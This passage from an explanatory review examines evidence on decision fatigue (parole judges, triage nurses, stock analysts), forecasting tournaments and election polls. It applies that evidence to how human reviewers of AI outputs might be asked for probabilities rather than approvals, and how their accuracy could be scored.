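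Formulas also don't cover every patient. In the German cancer study, suitable prognostic tools existed for only about a third of the patients. Most of the tools suited one moment, such as the start of treatment, and were of little use for a patient three months into a second course of drugs. Used alone, the tools were right about six-month survival 70.2% of the time, against 84.3% for the doctors, but the doctors' figure covers all the patients, so the two may reflect different mixes of cases.

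The radiology experiment tested the experts' reply most directly, because the researchers controlled who saw the extra information. As the reply claims, information that the AI lacked did help the radiologists, but they were bad at combining it with the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without AI.

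## Whether long runs of judgments wear people down, and whether forecasters are spared

Most of the doctors in these experiments judged no more than a few dozen cases, but a reviewer of AI outputs may judge hundreds in a shift. If deciding tires people and predicting doesn't, asking for predictions might improve accuracy late in a shift even if it makes no difference when reviewers are fresh.

Laboratory studies give this argument some support. *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts* (Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues, 2018) describes four studies by Vohs and colleagues in which people chose between consumer goods or college courses. Afterwards they gave up sooner, procrastinated more, and did less arithmetic and did it less well. People who only thought about the same options showed no such decline. But thinking about a product isn't the same as forecasting an outcome, and later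 attempts to replicate research of this kind have had poor results.

### The parole hearings

The best-known evidence that deciding wears people down is a study of Israeli judges. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, recorded 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on 50 days. Most were on parole requests, and the rest on changes to the terms of parole or imprisonment. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, in three sessions separated by a mid-morning snack and lunch. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

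Danziger and colleagues suggest that tired judges refuse more often because refusing is easier and leaves things as they are. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and favourable rulings 7.4, and the written verdicts for refusals were about half as long. When the researchers included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed in their analysis, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. They take this as a hint that judges tire from making decisions rather than from the passing of time, though cases and minutes rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

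The fall to nearly zero is the most quoted part of the result and the least reliable. It comes from a graph of the first 95% of cases in each session, and few sessions were long enough to reach the last positions on the graph. In their supplement, the researchers report a drop of about 45 percentage points if the graph stops at 80% of cases.

They also recorded only what the judges decided, not what the prisoners went on to do. The judges may have become worse at telling good risks from bad ones, or may simply have become stricter.

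The first objection is that the cases didn't come in random order. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, summarises a reply by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, who interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session. Such prisoners are less likely to get parole. If judges granted 50% of requests from prisoners with lawyers and 15% of the others, and a session had eight prisoners with lawyers followed by four without, the share of favourable rulings would fall from 50% to 15% without any change in how the judges decided.

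Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remains after controlling for whether a prisoner had a lawyer. As Glöckner points out, they didn't say whether it remains as steep.

### How planning around lunch can imitate fatigue

Glöckner's own objection is that the late positions in the data come mostly from sessions with many refusals. Refusals take less time than favourable rulings, and a session of fixed length reaches a twelfth case only if the first eleven went quickly.

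Planning around breaks makes this worse. Suppose a judge has five minutes left before lunch and can roughly guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. In Glöckner's model, 46% of the cases that end in refusal would fit into five minutes, but only 12% of those that end in a favourable ruling. Only about 13% of the cases that fit would therefore end favourably, compared with 36% of all cases. The judge leaves the longer cases until after the break, which raises the share of favourable rulings at the start of the next session.

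Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases in random order, heard in one-hour sessions by a judge who never tires. The share of favourable rulings started at about 45% and fell steeply towards the end of each session, much as it did in the real data.

The simulation assumes that judges know something about the next case, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges didn't. Glöckner reran it with a judge who knows nothing in advance and stops once the hour is up. The drop disappeared, but it returned, at about 15 points, when he also left out the last 5% of each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done, and made each ruling slightly resemble the one before it. Favourable rulings take longer, so time is more likely to run out during one of them, and leaving out the last cases removes more favourable rulings than refusals.

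He concludes that time management could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points. But it can't easily explain why judges were so lenient in the first case of the day, so some of the pattern must have another cause, such as the order of the prisoners or real fatigue.

Two of the original researchers have since returned to the same parole boards. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected 804 more rulings from 2005 to 2008, including those at the ends of sessions. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60% to about 30% over the course of a session. With controls, each later place in the session lowered a prisoner's chance by 1.4 percentage points, so someone heard tenth was about 12 points less likely to get parole than someone heard first. As in the original study, prisoners heard later had lawyers less often, but the decline did not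 depend on this. The researchers also tested several predictions of Glöckner's account and found little sign that time management was the main cause.

The effect therefore seems to be real but much smaller than the famous graph suggests. Some doubt remains about how the cases were ordered, because the two papers explain it differently. In 2011, the researchers wrote that the order nearly always depended on when a prisoner's lawyer arrived. In 2025, they wrote that officials had told them the prison service set the order at random. Only about 40% of the prisoners in the new data had a lawyer.

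Meier and colleagues also looked at who later returned to prison, which brings the study closer to a test of accuracy. The chance of a return rose by about one percentage point with each later place in the session. The researchers interpret this to mean that missing parole because of a late place made prisoners more likely to reoffend. If that is right, refusal was not the safe choice it may have seemed to a tired judge. But the same pattern would appear if riskier prisoners tended to come later, since they would get parole less often and reoffend more. The researchers did find, though, that prisoners heard early and late were about the same on nearly all the characteristics they could measure, such as earlier prison terms.

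### Ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues linked their result to ego depletion, the theory that self-control and careful thought use up a limited mental resource that rest or food can restore. If this theory were right, it would explain why a long run of decisions makes people fall back on the easiest answer.

Large replications have given the theory little support. Glöckner cites a preregistered 2016 project by Hagger, Chatzisarantis and others in which 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people. People who first did a task meant to deplete them did 0.04 standard deviations worse on the next one, a difference not distinguishable from zero. Glöckner calculates that the original drop in parole rates corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations, about 50 times as much. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, also report that several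 preregistered tests did not find the effect.

Supporters of the theory reply that the laboratory tasks were too mild to tire anyone. A morning of parole hearings is more demanding than a short computer exercise. Even Hagger and Chatzisarantis wrote afterwards that they believe ego depletion is real and similar to ordinary mental fatigue. The replications cast doubt on one explanation of decision fatigue, but they can't show that people judge as well in the seventh hour of work as in the first.

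Choudhury and Saravanan describe a shift among researchers towards explaining fatigue by motivation and attention instead of by a resource that runs out. This matters for review because a reviewer who has stopped making an effort might respond to a bonus, a warning or a more interesting question, while one whose resource has run out needs a break.

### Swedish nurses on the telephone

The most careful field test of decision fatigue is *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025). It used data from 1177, a Swedish telephone service on which nurses advise callers and rate how urgently each one needs care. The researchers developed their methods on one set of data. A journal then accepted their plan for analysing a second set, of 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, before they had access to it, so they couldn't choose an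 analysis to suit the results.

The researchers compared tired and rested nurses doing the same work in two ways. The first comparison used calls between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and taken four. The system assigned callers from a shared queue to both groups more or less at random. The second comparison was between calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, when a nurse took at least five calls in quick succession both before and after the break.

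The researchers hypothesized that tired nurses would rely more on their personal default, the rating a nurse gives most often for a given type of complaint. They also hypothesized that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, because sending a caller to a doctor is safer than asking more questions.

| Comparison | Odds of giving the default rating | Change in urgency rating, in standard deviations |
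|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | 1.07 times as high (0.94 to 1.20) | +0.05 (0.00 to +0.10) |
| Before a break against after it | 0.91 times as high (0.77 to 1.06) | −0.04 (−0.10 to +0.02) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as probable under the hypothesis that fatigue had no effect as under the hypothesis that it did.

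Those factors make the result look more decisive than it is. A Bayes factor depends on which effect sizes the researchers consider possible beforehand, and these researchers allowed for enormous ones, such as a shift of ten levels on a five-level scale. A small real effect then counts as evidence for no effect. Nurses at the end of the morning shift rated calls 0.07 levels more urgent than fresh nurses did, a significant difference on an ordinary one-sided test (*p* is about 0.03). If we repeat the calculation with effects of about 0.3 levels, the size the study was designed to detect, the factor for this comparison changes from 22:1 against fatigue to about 1.4:1 in favour of it, which is hardly evidence either way.

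Judging by the intervals, six hours of calls changed these nurses' ratings very little. When the nurses were tired, their ratings rose by at most about 0.15 levels, as if they had rated one call in seven a level too high. If they gave their default rating half the time when fresh, they gave it at most 55% of the time when tired.

Nobody checked whether the nurses' ratings were right. If tired nurses had stopped distinguishing between callers, they would probably have used their defaults more, and the test of defaults would have detected this. But if they had rated some serious cases too low and as many mild ones too high, their average rating would not have changed, and the test of defaults might not have detected the errors either. The nurses also used software that guided them through each caller's symptoms, which may have protected them from the effects of fatigue.

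### A review that found fatigue in almost half of tests

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) reached a more mixed conclusion in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*. They found 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. About 45% of the statistical tests showed a significant effect, in areas including diagnosis, prescribing and ordering medical tests. If fatigue had no effect and everyone had tested it in a single sound way, we would expect about 5%.

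The Swedish data show how such results can arise without fatigue. The share of calls that nurses rated most urgent rose from about 15% at 8 a.m. to 19% at 6 p.m. and 21% at midnight. Many earlier studies used the time of day to measure fatigue, and that method would have produced another positive result here. But the effect vanished or nearly vanished when Andersson and colleagues compared tired and fresh nurses at the same hour. They think that different people call in the evening, partly because ordinary clinics have closed.

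A count of statistically significant results also doesn't show how large the effects are. One study in Choudhury and Saravanan's review covered almost 1.6 million medical appointments, enough to make even a trivial difference significant. Another, of 39,157 court cases, found that fatigue had small and inconsistent effects on pretrial release. Maier and colleagues add that researchers have defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly, so two studies of it may be measuring different things.

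Even so, some of the positive results are probably real. Doctors writing prescriptions late in a clinic session may tire in ways that nurses using symptom software don't. Some studies also avoid the problems of the parole data. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* attributes poor lending decisions at a bank to fatigue, and reports that an electronic system fixed the order of applications, so credit officers could not sort them by difficulty.

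The Swedish nurses also answered a different kind of question from the parole judges. They rated urgency on a scale from "wait" to "immediately", which is neither a yes-or-no decision nor a probability. Graded answers may protect people from the effects of fatigue, but the study can't show this because it had no group of nurses who answered yes or no.

Another possible reason is that the judges had an easier option. Refusing parole saved a judge about two minutes and a few lines of writing, whereas none of the urgency ratings a nurse could give obviously saved that much work. For someone reviewing an AI agent's commands, the easier option is to approve, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after a long run of prompts. If tired people tend to choose the answer that takes the least effort, fatigue would make parole judges too strict and reviewers of AI too lenient. Asking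 for a prediction might then help simply because answering 3% takes about as much effort as answering 30%.

### Stock analysts who forecast all day

A study of stock analysts directly tests the second half of the argument, that predicting doesn't tire people. Analysts forecast companies' earnings, sometimes for several companies in a day, and the companies later publish the actual figures. Hirshleifer and colleagues studied 386,924 forecasts of annual earnings from 2002 to 2015.

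They measured accuracy by comparing each forecast's error with the median error of all analysts covering the same company at about the same time. In the table, higher relative accuracy is better. "Towards the consensus" means the forecast fell between the analyst's previous forecast and the average forecast of other analysts.

| Place in the analyst's day | Relative accuracy | Towards the consensus | Previous forecast reissued | Rounded to 0 or 5 cents |
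|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 27.8% | 57% | 29.5% |
| Second | 0.39 | 30.1% | 64% | 29.8% |
| Third | 0.24 | 32.2% | 74% | 29.7% |
| Fourth | 0.19 | 35.3% | 82% | 31.0% |
| Fifth or later | 0.11 | 37.7% | 90% | 28.3% |

As the day went on, analysts' forecasts became less accurate and closer to the consensus, and analysts more often repeated their old figures. We would expect tired people to take such shortcuts. The evidence that analysts also rounded more is much weaker. The table shows no trend, and the researchers found an increase only among companies with earnings above $1 a share. That increase was no longer significant when they compared each analyst's forecasts for the same company in the same year.

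The table also overstates the loss of accuracy, because analysts who issue five forecasts in a day may differ from those who issue one, and busy days differ from quiet ones. When the researchers compared forecasts by the same analyst on the same day, accuracy fell by about 0.11 from the first forecast to the fifth, less than a third of the drop in the table. About two-thirds of the forecasts were the only ones their analyst issued that day, so they couldn't contribute to this comparison.

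Analysts also choose the order in which they work. Choudhury and Saravanan describe another study, of 605,835 forecasts, which also found that accuracy falls over the day, and that analysts issue forecasts for important companies first. An analyst might begin with a company that has just released news, write a careful new forecast, and then confirm old figures for the others. The later forecasts would be less accurate and more often repeated, even if the analyst wasn't tired. To reduce this problem, Hirshleifer and colleagues left out forecasts made just after a company had announced its earnings, and their results hardly changed. They accept that they can't rule out every explanation of this kind without assigning the order at random.

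If fatigue explains even part of the pattern, it affects prediction too. The analysts had strong reasons to be accurate, long experience, and a public record of their errors, but their forecasts still got worse. In Barnea's experiments, people who made a series of predictions also gave more improbable forecasts later on, though this may have nothing to do with fatigue.

Review could wear people down more or less than the analysts' work does. An analyst may spend hours on a forecast, so the fifth in a day could be far more tiring than a reviewer's fiftieth probability estimate. But few analysts make more than a handful of forecasts a day, and a reviewer who makes hundreds has more chance to get bored. The study had no group of analysts who spent the day approving or rejecting other people's forecasts, so it can't show which kind of work deteriorates faster.

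Predictions have the advantage that they can be partly discounted when the people making them are tired. *Behavioral Biases of Analysts and Investors* (Hirshleifer, 2020) reports no evidence that the stock market fails to allow for analysts' fatigue. In the original study, share prices moved less in response to a revised forecast if the analyst had already issued others that day. An organisation could likewise adjust its reviewers' late estimates, for example by moving them towards the base rate. It can't adjust a late approval by degrees, so it has to accept the approval or pay for a second review.

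### Comparing the two questions over a shift

None of these studies had some people approve or reject and others predict through the same working day. The Swedish shifts suggest a good way to do it. Half the reviewers would start at 8 a.m. and half at 1 p.m. From 1 p.m. to 4 p.m., they would all take AI outputs from the same queue, so tired and fresh reviewers would judge similar outputs at the same time of day. Within each shift, the experimenters would randomly assign some reviewers to approve or reject and others to state a probability of harm, which a fixed rule would turn into a decision.

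The experimenters would plant both known bad outputs, as Anthropic did, and known good ones. They could then measure discrimination and threshold separately, which was not possible in the parole study. They would also need to fix the times of the breaks and keep the last cases before each break in the data. If reviewers could put off a long case until after lunch, the problem Glöckner identified would arise again.

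Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose fresh reviewers miss 30% of the planted bad outputs with either question, while tired reviewers miss 40% when asked to approve or reject and 30% when asked to predict. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the experiment would need about 700 judgments of planted bad outputs in each of the four groups. That means 70 reviewers per group if each sees ten planted bad outputs, and somewhat more in practice because some reviewers miss far more than others.

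Predictions may also take longer than approvals. After five hours, the people making predictions might have judged only half as many outputs, and would seem less tired for that reason alone. The experimenters should therefore compare the groups after equal numbers of outputs as well as after equal hours. The comparison at equal numbers would matter most to a company with a fixed queue to clear, since slower reviewers would have to work longer or leave outputs unchecked.

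Tired people can also take shortcuts when making predictions. The analysts repeated their old forecasts, and a reviewer could type 5% for every output. If the rule rejects anything above 10%, this approves everything, just as clicking "approve" every time would. The experimenters could detect this shortcut by checking whether each reviewer's probabilities vary less as the shift goes on, and a company could run the same check every day without waiting for outcomes.

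## Forecasting tournaments and election polls

In a forecasting tournament, people compete to give the most accurate probabilities for future events, such as whether a leader will lose power or a price will rise. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a series of these tournaments, starting with five university research groups. One group, the Good Judgment Project, did so well in the first two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four. The project also ran randomised experiments on its forecasters to find out what makes predictions more accurate.

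### The Good Judgment Project

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked. The researchers averaged each person's Brier score over days and questions. Forecasters' pay did not depend on their accuracy, but they could see their own scores and a ranking of the best forecasters.

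In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to no training or to one of two courses lasting about 45 minutes. The more effective course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for overconfidence. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join an online team. Team members were the most accurate, and people who worked alone without seeing other forecasts were the least accurate.

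The table shows Brier scores from the second year, halved to match the scale used so far. On that scale, always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.25.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
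| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Elite teams of the previous year's best | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

These averages partly reflect which questions people chose to answer. When the researchers compared forecasters on the same questions, training and teamwork each still improved accuracy.

A single outcome is weak evidence of skill. One question was whether there would be a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, which matched how often such clashes had happened, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coastguard officer. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question and untrained people working alone scored 0.66, where lower is better, although the trained teams did better over many questions. A company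 that judged its reviewers by one disaster could similarly mistake the less accurate ones for the better ones.

### Where the gains came from

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) estimates how much several changes contributed to the project's success. The table combines those figures with later results on training. The percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added together.

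| Possible cause | Estimated gain in accuracy | Tested by random assignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 6–12% over no training | Yes |
| Teams or prediction markets (where people bet on events) | about 10% over working alone | Yes |
| Feedback | unknown | No, every forecaster got it |
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | about 10% over the other research groups | No |
| A better formula for combining forecasts | 35% over a simple average | Not needed, since both methods can use the same forecasts |

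The training figures come from *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which covers all four years. Courses of less than an hour improved scores by 10–12% in the first two years and 6–7% in the last two. The analysis left out people who answered too few questions. In the first year, 152 untrained forecasters met the minimum, compared with 119 and 113 in the two trained groups. If the weaker trained forecasters were more likely to drop out, the figures exaggerate the benefit. But Mellers and colleagues included nearly everyone in their analysis of the first year and also found a benefit.

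In the fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which of the course's principles they had used. Forecasts based on how often similar events had happened were the most accurate. Such figures may be easier to find for easy questions, so this doesn't prove that using them made the forecasts more accurate. But the result is consistent with the improvement among German cancer doctors who had learned to start from survival figures for similar patients.

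The effect of feedback is much less clear. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts and found that people were overconfident by only about 3%, or 1% when they had both training and a team. In an earlier study by Tetlock, 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions without prompt feedback and were persistently overconfident. Feedback could explain the difference, but so could training, incentives or practice.

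Chang and colleagues found that forecasters with a year's experience had no significant advantage over newcomers, although they should have if being scored makes people better forecasters. Untrained veterans scored the same as untrained newcomers in the second year and 9% worse in the third. The third-year comparison is hard to interpret because some of the project's new members had already been forecasting for rival groups. Forecasters had to wait months for many outcomes, whereas someone reviewing an AI agent's commands might see the result within minutes.

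*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that skill was surprisingly consistent among 743 forecasters over two years, and that reasoning ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted it. In the second year, the researchers put 60 of the best forecasters into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. They did far better than everyone else, but the researchers didn't leave some of the best forecasters in ordinary teams for comparison. Their success could therefore have come from their ability, their teammates, the flattering title or their effort, as they made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams.

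Selecting people by their forecasting record may also be no better than selecting people who know the subject. A 2022 tournament on risks to humanity included 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

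The largest gain in the table came from combining forecasts. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) explains that the project's formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the average away from 50%, for example from 70% to 90%. This adjustment can make sense when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two forecasters each find a different clue that raises their estimate to 70%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both forecasters had found the same clue, 70% would be right. Reviewers who look at the same AI output on the same screen have mostly the same evidence, so a company that moved their average towards 0% or 100% could easily make it less accurate.

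None of these results can show that predicting is better than approving, because everyone in a tournament predicts. The project only compared trained forecasters with untrained ones and teams with individuals. An hour of training on base rates might help someone who approves an agent's commands just as much. The 2023 review also reports that over half of the gain from training, teams and elite teams came from reducing noise, meaning random variation in forecasts, and approvals can be noisy too. An experiment could separate the effects of training and predicting by training half of a company's reviewers, then asking half of each group for predictions and the other half for approvals.

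### Forecasting and political attitudes

Predicting might also reduce bias if it makes people consider how they could be wrong. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes tested this in an experiment published in 2019. According to *Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018), the researchers recruited people for a months-long tournament, then randomly assigned some to forecast and others to a control group that didn't. One question was whether President Trump would announce in his first 100 days that the United States was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement.

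By the end, the forecasters held more moderate views on a range of policies and were less inclined to see the other side as extremists. In a summary that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), the researchers group forecasting with other exercises that make people less sure of themselves. These include explaining how causes lead to effects and defending an opinion to an audience whose views are hard to guess.

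But a moderate opinion isn't necessarily more accurate. If one party is right about a policy, its supporters become less accurate when they move towards the other party's position. The change in how people saw their opponents is more relevant to error, because researchers can compare those beliefs with what the opponents think.

The forecasters also spent months on the task, so the effect may have come from following political news closely rather than from stating probabilities. Answering one prediction question before approving an AI output is a much weaker intervention. The forecasting company Good Judgment describes the result as applying to participants who "actively engaged" in predicting. If the analysis left out forecasters who lost interest, those who remained may have been more open-minded from the start.

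In Chen (2023), *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, 518 people in an online tournament made forecasts about topics such as poverty and war, then read either similar or diverse forecasts and reasons that supposedly came from teammates. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two groups, and people who saw similar views rated conservatives more warmly than those who saw diverse ones. Everyone made forecasts, so the experiment didn't retest the 2019 result, but it doesn't support the idea that forecasters become less partisan because they see diverse views.

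### "Whom will you vote for?" and "Who will win?"

Pollsters usually ask people whom they intend to vote for, but the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, has also asked who they think will win. Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, compared the answers the same people gave to both questions, usually about a month before a presidential election. They judged each question by whether the candidate named most often went on to win.

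| | Whom will you vote for? | Who will win? |
|---|---|---|
| National elections right, out of 15 | 11 | 12 |
| State races right, out of 345 | 239 (69.3%) | 279 (80.9%) |
| Right in the 76 state races where the answers disagreed | 18 | 58 |
| Average error in the predicted vote share, by state | 11.5 points | 6.7 points |

Asking people who they expect to win predicts elections better than asking how they will vote, because people know more than their own vote. They may know how friends and relatives plan to vote, and which of them might change their minds or stay at home. Rothschild and Wolfers calculate that people say who they expect to win as if they had each polled 20 friends.

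Suppose 55% of a state's voters will choose the winner. If you ask one random voter who they will vote for, they will name the winner 55% of the time. If that voter instead asks 20 other random voters and names the candidate most of them support, they will be right about 67% of the time. The gap is similar in the national surveys, where on average 56.7% of respondents intended to vote for the winner and 68.5% expected the winner to win.

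The advantage is greatest in small surveys. The state surveys had only 38 respondents on average. In the invented state, the votes of 38 people would correctly predict the winner about 73% of the time, and their expectations would do so about 99% of the time. The real improvement was smaller, partly because friends tend to resemble each other and hear the same news. The national surveys had over 1,200 respondents on average, enough for the usual question to predict the winner nearly as well.

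Asking people who will win doesn't remove errors that most of them share. In 1980, only 46% of respondents expected Ronald Reagan to beat Jimmy Carter, and forecasts based on the expectation question were right in 58% of the states surveyed. People also tend to expect their own candidate to win. Rothschild and Wolfers argue that this can be reasonable, since a person's vote and those of their friends are evidence about the result. This argument can't explain the wishful predictions of Park's basketball viewers, because the experimenters had assigned them their teams.

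Poll respondents who are asked how they will vote report a single fact about themselves, while reviewers who are asked to approve or reject an AI's work can already use everything they know. Asking reviewers for a prediction instead should help most where they would otherwise answer from personal preference and the outcome depends on other people. For example, someone checking an AI-written notice to staff could predict how many colleagues will misunderstand it instead of saying whether they find it clear. Knowing what colleagues think is much less useful for judging whether a command will delete a needed file.

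### When rejection hides the outcome

Forecasters in a tournament can't stop the events they predict, but a reviewer who rejects an action prevents anyone from learning what its outcome would have been. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note the same problem in courts, where real judges are hard to compare with algorithms because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 AI outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and a fixed rule rejects any output that a reviewer gives more than a 10% chance of being harmful.

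| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved outputs | 600, each given a 5% risk | 900, each given a 5% risk |
| Harmful outputs among them | 30 | 50 |
| Rejected outputs | 400, each given an 80% risk | 100, each given a 50% risk |
| Harmful outputs among them | 70 | 50 |
| Brier score on approved outputs | 0.048 | 0.053 |
| Brier score on all outputs | 0.243 | 0.072 |

The company sees outcomes only for the approved outputs. On those, reviewer A is perfectly calibrated and scores slightly better than reviewer B. But A estimated an 80% risk of harm for 400 outputs, of which only 17.5% were harmful. Over all the outputs, A scores far worse than the 0.09 that someone would get by answering 10% every time. A's strictness would be the better policy only if approving a harmful output were more than 14 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one.

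Feedback wouldn't correct A's mistake, because A only learns the outcomes of outputs A rated at 5% risk. Scoring only approved outputs also undermines the Brier score's reward for honesty. If A thinks an output has a 9% risk, reporting 9% gets it approved and adds an expected score of 0.082, worse than A's average of 0.048. Reporting 11% gets the output rejected, so it never counts. A reviewer who wants a good record therefore has an incentive to reject every doubtful case.

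The same outcomes also go unseen when reviewers approve or reject, but missing them is a bigger problem for a company that relies on predictions, because it needs to know whether events given an 80% risk happen about 80% of the time.

### Ways to score the missing cases

One remedy is to let a few rejected actions go ahead, chosen at random. If the company carries out 5% of them, each one counts as 20 rejections in the reviewer's score. For reviewer A, the company would carry out 20 actions, and three or four would probably do harm. A's forecasts imply 16, so even this small sample would reveal the error. Smaller errors require larger samples. The company would need to carry out about 85 rejected actions, and accept that about 30 would do harm, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a stated risk of 50% is really 35%.

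This might be tolerable for misfiled calendar entries, but not for leaked passwords. A specialist could investigate the sampled actions instead of carrying them out, although this takes time and the specialist may be wrong. Either way, the company has to choose the sample at random, because if managers let through only the rejected actions that look safe, they will underestimate the harm the rest would have done.

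A sandbox run tests the action without most of the danger. Zhong and colleagues' experimental file system already does this for changes to a user's files. Sometimes a company doesn't need to run the action at all. If a reviewer stops an agent from deleting 4,000 customer records, the company can see whether anyone needs one of them in the next three months. More complex systems are expensive to copy, and a copy can't show how a customer would have reacted to an unsent email.

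Planted errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, avoid the problem because the company knows the answer in advance. It has to plant known good outputs too. Reviewing all these planted outputs takes time, and measuring one person's skill requires many of them. If a reviewer misses 30% of 50 planted errors, their true miss rate could be from about 17% to 43%. Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than real ones. If they make bad outputs much more common than usual, reviewers who notice may raise their estimates of how likely ordinary outputs are to be bad.

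The last option is to compare each reviewer's probability with other reviewers' probabilities for the same output. The 2023 review by Mellers and colleagues describes research in which the people whose forecasts were closest to the group's combined forecast were among the most accurate. This measure is available before anyone knows the outcome, so it works for rejected actions as well as approved ones. However, several people must judge each output without seeing one another's answers, which multiplies the work of review.

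It also rewards shared mistakes, just as asking raters to predict one another's answers does. If every reviewer gave an 80% risk to reviewer A's 400 rejected outputs, A would get a perfect score on them, and someone who correctly said 17.5% would get the worst score in the company. In tournaments, researchers could eventually check the group's forecasts against events, but a company would have to audit some rejected actions or run them in a sandbox before it could trust its reviewers' consensus.
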